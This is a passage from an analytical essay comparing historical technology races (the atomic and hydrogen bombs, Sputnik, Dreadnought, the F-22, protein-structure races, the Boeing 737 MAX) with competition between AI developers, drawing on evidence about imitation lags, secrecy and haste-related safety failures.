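The German project never became large. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what it needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. Holloway has seen an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on it. Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg miscalculated how much uranium a bomb needed, had little interest in building one, or deliberately hid what he knew.

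The essay *Are you really in a race?* argues that the Manhattan Project was racing Germany after Germany had decided not to race for the bomb. This is right about Germany, but the Americans could not see inside the German programme when they began full-scale work in 1942. If they had waited for certainty and Germany had been building a bomb, Hitler might have had the only atomic bombs in the world. Continuing to race is harder to defend from late 1944, when it became clear that the Germans had given up.

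Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. He later wrote that most colleagues who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would damage their careers. The government had its own reasons to continue without a German rival. It was still fighting Japan and had spent most of the project's $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

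### What Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and spies gave the Soviet Union

Stalin knew about the American bomb before the United States used it on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and Soviet agents had reported that the first test would take place in July. But in May, Beria and Kurchatov had asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or searching for uranium.

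Hiroshima changed Stalin's behaviour mainly by showing him how valuable the bomb was, since he had already had years of reports that one was possible. The explosion was more powerful than Soviet intelligence had predicted, and Stalin expected the Americans to use their monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. The end of the war also freed people and factories, so the Soviet bomb programme would probably have expanded somewhat anyway, but the speed and scale of the expansion strongly suggest that Hiroshima was the main cause.

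On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Americans released an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth (Arms Control Wonk, *The Smyth Report*, 2011). It described which methods of producing bomb material had worked but left out most of the engineering details. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how physicists in Pennsylvania who had no part in the secret work started from the report and worked out a good deal more for themselves.

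Soviet readers studied the Smyth Report closely. The first American edition included a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the reactors from working, and the editors removed that sentence from the second. The Russian translation followed the second edition but kept the sentence, so the translators must have compared the two.

The Soviets learned from the report which methods were worth trying, but this may have saved them less than it would have saved a poorer programme, because Stalin paid for every method at once. Spies supplied details the report left out. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, passed on a description of the plutonium bomb. He also reported that plutonium nuclei sometimes split on their own, which makes a simple design unworkable. Soviet physicists did not yet have plutonium of their own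 to test. Their first bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, copied the American design.

### How much time spying saved

The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies saved the Soviet Union about two years. Wellerstein (2015), in replies to readers of *Why spy?*, says the time saved is hard to measure because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. In *Soviet scientists speak out*, Yuli Khariton, the Soviet bomb's chief designer, and Yuri Smirnov reject the claim that espionage, rather than science, produced the bomb. They had a professional interest in crediting the scientists, as the KGB did in crediting its spies. But Khariton also told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

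Much of the disagreement is about which part of the work determined how long the bomb took to build. The Soviet Union had almost no uranium in 1945. Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Faults later shut down the first plutonium reactor, and Kurchatov's target date for the bomb slipped from 1947 to 1949.

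Suppose that producing the plutonium took four years, and that designing the bomb without help would have taken five. Stealing the design might have cut the design work to three years, but the bomb would have arrived only one year sooner, because the designers would have had to wait for the plutonium. If designing the bomb without help would have taken less than four years, the stolen design would have saved no time. Spying probably reduced the Soviet designers' work by more than it shortened the programme. Its largest effect may have been persuading Stalin to start the project in the first place.

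The Americans were much worse at judging Soviet progress. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found that people with more access to secrets generally expected the Soviet bomb to take longer. The estimates of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ranged from 5 to 20 years. Groves knew that an Allied trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, but he underestimated how many people and factories Stalin would divert to the search for more. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spies. In September 1948 the CIA put the most likely date for a Soviet test in mid-1953, almost four years too late.

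### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test set off another American rush, this time to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, which joins light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission opposed building one. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes supporters' view that the Soviets would build one sooner or later and that holding back would make the United States a second-class power.

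On 27 January 1950, Klaus Fuchs signed a confession in London that he had spied for the Soviet Union. Four days later, President Truman sided with supporters of the hydrogen bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession influenced his decision, while Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), writes that it came too late. But the confession gave supporters another argument for speed, because Fuchs had known about the early American work on fusion.

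Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing about it until Truman's announcement appeared on the front page of The New York Times. He then asked for draft orders, which Stalin signed before the end of February 1950. The Americans would not have a workable design until 1951, so the Soviet leaders were reacting to a rival's intention rather than to a breakthrough, much as OpenAI later reacted to a largely mistaken rumour about mathematics.

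American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. Andrei Sakharov, who invented the programme's first bomb design, later wrote that Stalin would have taken restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. But restraint might have delayed the programme, since Beria had ignored the scientists' recommendation until the Americans acted.

Stolen information helped the Soviets less with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had passed on an early American concept that could not work, and Soviet scientists kept trying to develop a version of it until 1954. A follower that copies a leader's unfinished research can also copy its mistakes. Sakharov's alternative design worked in August 1953, and the Soviets tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the first American one. American progress had made the Soviet weapon scientists hurry, but Holloway concludes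 from a letter they wrote that month that they had found the crucial idea themselves.

### Safety in the bomb programmes

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, which would release more heat and fuse more nuclei, until the reaction spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon judged this practically impossible.

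Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report dated August 1946. At each temperature, they compared the energy fusion would add to the air with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Even if nitrogen fused as readily as the laws of physics could allow, the losses were larger, so the reaction would die out. They acknowledged that the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, and recommended further work.

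Competition does not seem to have made the physicists skip this check, although secrecy limited who could review it. The danger would have killed them too, and a few people could investigate it on paper without delaying the project. Competitors are least likely to skip or rush checks that take so little effort.

A later calculation, for the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, was badly wrong. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly contribute. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers were racing the Soviet Union, but a slower programme could have made the same mistake in physics.

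Two Los Alamos scientists died of radiation from criticality accidents, in which enough nuclear material comes together to start an unplanned chain reaction. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was holding part of a metal shell away from the same core with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped.

Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender and before the Soviet Union had a bomb, so fear of losing a race is a poor explanation for either. Slotin was demonstrating a procedure to colleagues and had left out the spacers that should have kept the shell open. Wartime habits may have made such shortcuts seem normal. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos moved these experiments to remote control, which was slower but required no technical breakthrough.

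The case that haste caused harm is stronger for the Soviet programme. From 1949 the plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, poured highly radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villages downstream used for water. Its managers could have waited until they had built enough storage, but that would have delayed the first bombs. They also worked for Beria, and the scientists believed their lives depended on the result.

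### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States first tried to match it in December, but the rocket exploded on the launch pad. On 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, a US Army team succeeded with Explorer 1.

That interval makes the Americans look faster at developing a rocket than they were. The army team, led by Wernher von Braun, had already flown a very similar one in September 1956 but did not have permission to launch a satellite until Sputnik prompted the government to grant it. Explorer 1 also weighed only about 14 kilograms, compared with Sputnik's 84, so the United States put a satellite in orbit well before it matched Soviet lifting power. Similarly, Google responded quickly to ChatGPT because it already had a conversational model.

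The larger response to Sputnik was institutional. In 1958 the US government created NASA, its civilian space agency, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded military research. Congress also approved about $1 billion for education, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and foreign languages. These measures took much longer than a launch to produce results, but they continued after the alarm had faded.

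Spending rose most after another Soviet success, Yuri Gagarin's flight into space in April 1961. President Kennedy asked his advisers for a space programme the United States could win. Von Braun recommended a Moon landing, partly because it would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so their lead would count for less. In economists' terms, he was looking for a stage of the race at which the follower could leapfrog the leader. NASA's spending grew from about $740 million (0.9% of the federal budget) in 1961 to $5.9 billion (4.4%) in 1966. The Soviet Union committed to landing a person on the Moon only in 1964, and the Americans landed there in 1969.

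Sputnik also strengthened fears of a "missile gap", although the Americans were in fact far ahead. A rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead to America, and many officials expected the Soviets to build hundreds of them. *Are you really in a race?* treats the American build-up that followed Sputnik as a second sprint based on a mistake.

By September 1961, spy satellite photographs had shown American intelligence that the Soviets had no lead in missiles. The United States still deployed about 1,000 missiles of a new type, the Minuteman. As with the fear of a German bomb, the programme had gained supporters and purposes of its own by the time the original fear proved unfounded. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders decided to match the American numbers, so the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had helped to produce an arms race. Holloway explains that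 the Soviet leaders had no military need for so many weapons but wanted the Americans to treat them as equals.

### Three disasters and the part haste played

The clearest case of haste causing deaths came during that missile race. On 24 October 1960 Soviet engineers were preparing the first flight of the R-16 missile, which Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin wanted to launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. When faults appeared, crews worked on the rocket without draining its fuel. The second-stage engine ignited while people were still around the launch pad, killing Nedelin and roughly a hundred others, though counts differ. The immediate cause was electrical, but most of the victims died because their commanders would not take the time to drain the rocket and clear the area.

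Haste was only part of the cause of the Apollo 1 fire. On 27 January 1967 a fire in the cabin killed three American astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out. The investigation also found poor wiring and workmanship. Kennedy's deadline of 1970 had put pressure on the schedule, but NASA had used pure oxygen in earlier spacecraft without a fatal fire. It did not classify the rehearsal as dangerous because the rocket had no fuel in it, and more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to question that assumption.

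Soviet secrecy may have deprived NASA of a warning about oxygen fires. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union concealed the accident until the 1980s. The warning might have made little difference, though, because NASA already knew of oxygen fires in American tests.

Three months after the Apollo fire, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. All three earlier uncrewed flights or launch attempts of the new spacecraft had gone seriously wrong. The Soviet Union had not sent anyone into space for two years, during which the Americans had flown ten crewed missions, and its leaders wanted a success to celebrate. This is strong evidence that competition hurried the decision to put a person on board. Another uncrewed test might not have revealed the parachute problem, since other faults had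 spoiled the earlier attempts, but it would have put nobody at risk.

The accidents also delayed both competitors. NASA flew no astronauts for 20 months after its fire, and the Soviet Union flew no cosmonauts for 18 months after Komarov's death. The Americans redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and still reached the Moon before their deadline. In models of safety, caution slows a developer down, but those models usually leave out the months it can lose after a disaster.

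### How long rivals took to catch up

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists the years in which countries first acquired six strategic technologies. The next table gives the first two countries for each technology, with months added where the date is clear.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
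| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | About 1 year |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

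The median lag is about ten months. By comparison, most measurements put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind American ones. But the median depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of August 1953, which used Sakharov's design, was much less powerful than the American one. If the Soviet Union caught up only with its two-stage bomb in 1955, the lag was three years and the median rises to about two years. Similarly, the first American in space made a 15-minute flight, and the United States took another nine months to put a person in orbit. The order in the intercontinental missile row reflects when each country had missiles ready for use, although the Soviet Union tested one first, in 1957.

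The lags were shortest when the follower's programme was already well advanced at the time its rival succeeded. The fission bomb is a better guide to how long a follower needs when it starts a full-scale effort only after seeing the result. The Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima, even with a copy of the American design, while the Americans had taken about three and a half. Gordin points out that no country has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. Knowing that a bomb was possible helped followers decide to build one, but they still had to produce the uranium or plutonium.

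Third countries usually took much longer. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, seven years after the United States, and in 2003 China became the third country to launch a person into space, 42 years after Gagarin's flight. The lags in the table are all between two superpowers that spent enormous sums to match each other, so they probably understate how long an ordinary rival would take.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

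Governments ran both the bomb and space programmes. Stalin could put hundreds of thousands of people to work on uranium while much of his country lay in ruins, and a Soviet weapons scientist could not resign and join an American laboratory. AI companies, by contrast, have to raise money and persuade researchers to stay. They can also make money from the second-best product, which neither superpower could do.

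Every nuclear weapon needs scarce physical material. Wellerstein notes that most of the work of building one goes into making that material, so a thief with a stolen blueprint would still have most of the work to do. A stolen AI model would run immediately on suitable chips. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since a follower needs them to train and run its own models. Groves's near-monopoly of uranium slowed the Soviet programme, but it lasted only until the Soviets searched in earnest and found large deposits in eastern Germany. A country cannot get advanced chips by finding a new natural deposit, so controls on chips could last longer.

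Nuclear explosions are also hard to hide from a rival with the right instruments. The United States detected the first Soviet test from its radioactive traces, and Truman announced the test within a month. Holloway notes that the American detection system was ready only just in time. The Soviet Union had no comparable system in November 1952, so it could not determine how powerful the first American hydrogen bomb was, or even be sure that it was one. By 1954 it was collecting debris by aircraft and could confirm that the American Castle Bravo test was a fusion explosion. An AI company can test an internal model without leaving such traces, so its rivals must rely on rumours, spies and whatever the company chooses to reveal.

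## Studies of industry and science: the cost of copying, secrecy and quality

Companies in ordinary industries rely on rumours and departing staff too, and they learn about each other quickly. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year. These figures are rough because firms can't be sure when a competitor learned something.

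### What it costs to imitate

*Imitation Costs and Patents*, a 1981 study by Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, measured what rivals gain by copying a product instead of developing it first. It covered 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost of imitating the other 14. The costs included research, factories and equipment, and starting manufacturing and marketing.

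Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost, on average, about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of the innovator's cost. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that its patents did not reveal.

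The 70% figure compares the imitator's development time with the innovator's, so it does not give the length of the innovator's lead. Mansfield and colleagues measured the imitator's time from the start of its own research, which may have been long before the innovator's product went on sale. Suppose an innovator takes four years to develop a product and an imitator would take 2.8. If the imitator starts on the day of the launch, its version arrives 2.8 years later. But if the innovator commits to the product after one year and the imitator finds out 18 months after that, the imitator can start 18 months before the launch and finish only 1.3 years after it. Short lags between AI developers are therefore compatible with a high cost of imitation.

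These ratios probably understate what followers save, because they cover only products that reached the market. Innovators also pay for projects that fail, and a follower can avoid many of those by waiting for a success. The study doesn't separate what followers save by learning that a product is feasible from what they save by examining the finished product.

The median patent raised the cost of imitation by only 11%, and competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The median increase was about 30% for drugs, compared with 10% in chemicals and 7% in electronics and machinery. Mansfield added in *R&D and Innovation* (1984) that firms outside the drug industry would still have introduced more than three quarters of their patented innovations without patent protection.

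The main result, that companies keep innovating even when rivals can copy them for less, can therefore apply to AI, where developers rely little on patents. But the 65% figure shouldn't, because it includes the cost of factories and production lines, while an AI follower pays mostly for computing power and researchers, and can sometimes distil the leader's model. The sample also consisted of recent products chosen more or less at random, so it is weak evidence about a breakthrough as large as AGI.

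### Secrecy and speed matter more than patents

If patents offer so little protection, firms must protect their inventions in other ways. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed American manufacturers in 1994 and received answers from 1,478 research laboratories. Managers estimated the share of their recent innovations that each method had effectively protected, and one innovation could count under several methods. The table gives the average answers from the main analysis, which covered about 1,100 laboratories.

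| Innovations | Secrecy | Lead time | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new products | 51% | 53% | 35% |
| All new processes | 51% | 38% | 23% |
| Drugs (products) | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| Semiconductors (products) | 60% | 53% | 27% |
| Computers (products) | 44% | 61% | 41% |
| Communications equipment (products) | 47% | 66% | 26% |

Lead time, the advantage of reaching the market first, protected products better than processes, while secrecy protected both equally well. A competitor can buy a new product and take it apart, but can't easily see inside the factory where it was made.

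AI has a similar division between product and process. Anyone can test a released model, but the developer can hide how it was trained, as OpenAI did with o1. Rivals can still learn more from an AI model than from most products, because they can distil it by training their own models on its outputs.

Cohen and colleagues compared surveys of large firms in 33 industries from 1983 and 1994 and found that secrecy had become much more important. It was not among the top two methods of protecting products in any of these industries in 1983, but was in the top two in 24 of them by 1994. The size of the change is uncertain because the surveys used different scales. Cohen and colleagues did not know what caused it, but suggested that tougher competition might have contributed, because a firm can tighten secrecy quickly and cheaply, while a longer lead over rivals takes time to build. In Japan, managers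 who answered the same questions in the 1990s rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods, so competition alone does not determine how much firms rely on it.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, used a national survey covering 2008 to 2015 and found that American firms still considered trade secrets more important than patents on inventions. Neither this survey nor the earlier one shows how a particular firm changes its habits after a rival's breakthrough.

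Publishing less would slow rivals only if papers spread knowledge faster than it spreads by other routes. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* offers some evidence that they do. It measured how long firms took to cite each other's work and found that the most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. Citations appear well after people start using an idea, so the difference between the two lags is more informative than either figure alone.

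### Why Germany copied a battleship faster than China copied a fighter

Mansfield studied mostly ordinary commercial goods. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that the most advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past 150 years, even though information now travels faster.

They give two reasons. First, a country needs laboratories, machine tools and skilled workers before it can use stolen designs, and modern weapons require far more of these than older ones did. Second, much of the necessary know-how is tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. This knowledge is now spread across thousands of engineers, so a spy or defector can carry away only a fraction of it.

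The growth in the number of parts shows why experience matters. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Going from 300 components to 300,000 raises the number of pairs that could interfere with each other from about 45,000 to 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

A rival may be unable to copy a technology even with a complete design. The Soviet Union obtained information about the quiet propellers of American submarines through a spy ring, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The United States struggled to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads after most of the staff who had made it in the 1980s had left. Reproducing it took ten years and more than $90 million, according to Gilli and Gilli.

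An older case is HMS Dreadnought, the battleship that Britain commissioned in 1906. It was faster and better protected than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany had only slightly more than a decade of experience building modern warships. Its navy had known about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903, but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905 because its chief, Admiral Tirpitz, feared the cost.

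Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years. Its companies were making modern turbines by 1910 or 1911, and it could draw on its strong civilian steel and chemical industries. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, which suggests the two fleets had similar technology.

Germany knew before 1906 that other countries were considering a battleship like Dreadnought, but it pursued one seriously only when Britain's decision threatened to leave its fleet behind. Dreadnought also made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of these than Germany did. A breakthrough can therefore weaken the leader's accumulated advantage and give a follower a better chance in the next phase of the race.

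China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter went more slowly. The United States put the F-22 into service in 2005, and China began work on its own stealth fighter in the late 1990s. China had foreign investment, access to a global components market, and stolen data, all of which should have made copying easier. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged the Chinese aircraft still inferior about twenty years later.

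Aircraft engines were a particular weakness for China. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on them since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. He was replying to political scientists who think a sufficiently determined state can always catch up. The evidence ends around 2018. China has since mass-produced its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines, which is real progress, though production numbers don't show how well the aircraft would perform against an F-22.

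Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, questioned whether the two cases are comparable. Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had the idea of an all-big-gun ship first, so it may have been unusually easy to copy. Farley also argued in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that export controls and intellectual property law restrict China's access to key technologies. If they do, China's slow pace partly reflects legal barriers that Germany did not face.

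The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that several of Dreadnought's components were new, and that the F-22 also improved on earlier aircraft. Its stealth, for example, built on that of the F-117. The reply makes the two weapons look more alike, but it doesn't answer the point about legal barriers. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity, law and differences in national industry.

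The short lag between American and Chinese developers is evidence against applying the argument directly to AI models. The argument fits advanced chips much better, because chipmaking depends on extremely precise equipment and long experience. It also fits AI that armed forces have to build into weapons. In *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that new technologies, including AI, will not let countries avoid the difficulty of producing advanced ships and aircraft.

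### What a race does to the quality of science

None of this evidence measures whether competitors do worse work when they hurry. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested that in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), using thousands of protein structures. A protein's structure is the arrangement of its atoms. Biologists usually work it out by growing crystals of the protein and recording how the crystals scatter X-rays. They then deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

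This field suits the question because the archive records both dates and quality. Hill and Stein measured speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. They measured quality with standard scores for how fine the detail is, how well the structure fits data the team had set aside as a check, and how many of its angles are physically implausible.

The researchers could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they estimated how important each protein structure would have looked before anyone solved it. Their statistical model used facts available at that point, such as how much scientists had already published about the protein, to predict how many citations the structure would attract. A team working on a protein with high predicted citations should expect competitors, and these proteins did attract more competing teams.

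Researchers finished the highest-potential structures faster and at lower quality. This is the tradeoff in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, where waiting improves a result but risks losing the credit for it.

Important proteins might be harder to work with, and that could lower quality without any rush, but it probably does not explain the whole pattern. Difficulty alone should not make teams finish sooner. Hill and Stein also had a better test, because some structures came from structural genomics groups, large consortia that governments and other funders had set up to solve many structures. Scientists in these groups had less to gain from publishing first. The link between importance and lower quality was weaker for their structures, but it should have been just as strong if difficulty were the whole explanation.

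Suppose, for example, that university teams score 10 points lower on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while the consortia score 3 points lower. Difficulty could explain the 3 points that both groups lose, and competition would most likely explain the university teams' other 7. This assumes that difficulty affects both groups equally. The consortia also had different equipment and chose proteins differently, so the comparison is strong evidence, though weaker than an experiment.

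In an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein estimated that improving the low-quality structures produced in haste had cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Competition can apparently lower quality even when the losers still get most of the reward. In *Scooped!*, a companion study of races to solve the same structure, they found that the losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received about 20% fewer citations.

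The result applies most directly to AI developers racing for scientific credit, as when Buckmaster and Alpöge published their Euler proof before they had made it readable. It is weaker evidence about safety. A poor protein structure mainly wastes other scientists' time, and they can see its quality scores and redo the work. A developer whose haste could cause an accident has more reason to be careful, but its customers and rivals may have no comparable score to check.

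### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually clear case of a company responding to a rival by changing its plans for a product that lives depend on. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets along with 200 from Boeing. Six weeks later Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, which put new engines on the existing design.

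The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The strongest official statement about competition comes from the September 2020 final report by the Democratic majority of the US House transportation committee. The report listed production pressure as one of five main themes, traced it to Boeing's need to compete with the A320neo, and described efforts to cut costs and protect the schedule. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. This gave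 Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, which it left out of the pilots' manual.

The accident investigators concentrated on technical and human causes. Indonesia's 2019 report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on one sensor, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond, and a badly calibrated replacement part, but not rivalry with Airbus. Ethiopia's investigators also blamed MCAS and the false sensor readings, while American investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. These findings don't rule out competition as a cause, since such investigations seldom examine a manufacturer's commercial motives.

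Two other reviews looked at how regulators approved the aircraft. An international panel reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process, and did not find that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer.

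Competition with Airbus therefore explains Boeing's choice of an updated 737 and much of its resistance to simulator training better than it explains why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing had used two sensors for a similar system on a military tanker, so it knew of a safer design. Its engineers assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a failure, and the company did not properly reconsider that assumption after making MCAS more powerful. A company with more time could have made the same mistake, but it would have had more chances to catch it.

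Airbus was in the same race, and the A320neo has had no comparable design failure. Competition made shortcuts more tempting for Boeing but did not force it to take them. The shortcuts also cost Boeing far more than they saved. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost the company more than $20 billion while Airbus kept selling its competing aircraft.

Like Boeing, AI developers do much of their own safety assessment under commercial pressure. But Boeing's customers could see the crashes, regulators could ground every aircraft, and investigators could demand the company's records. An AI developer that similarly skimped on safety assessment of an internal model might face none of these checks until the model caused harm outside the company.
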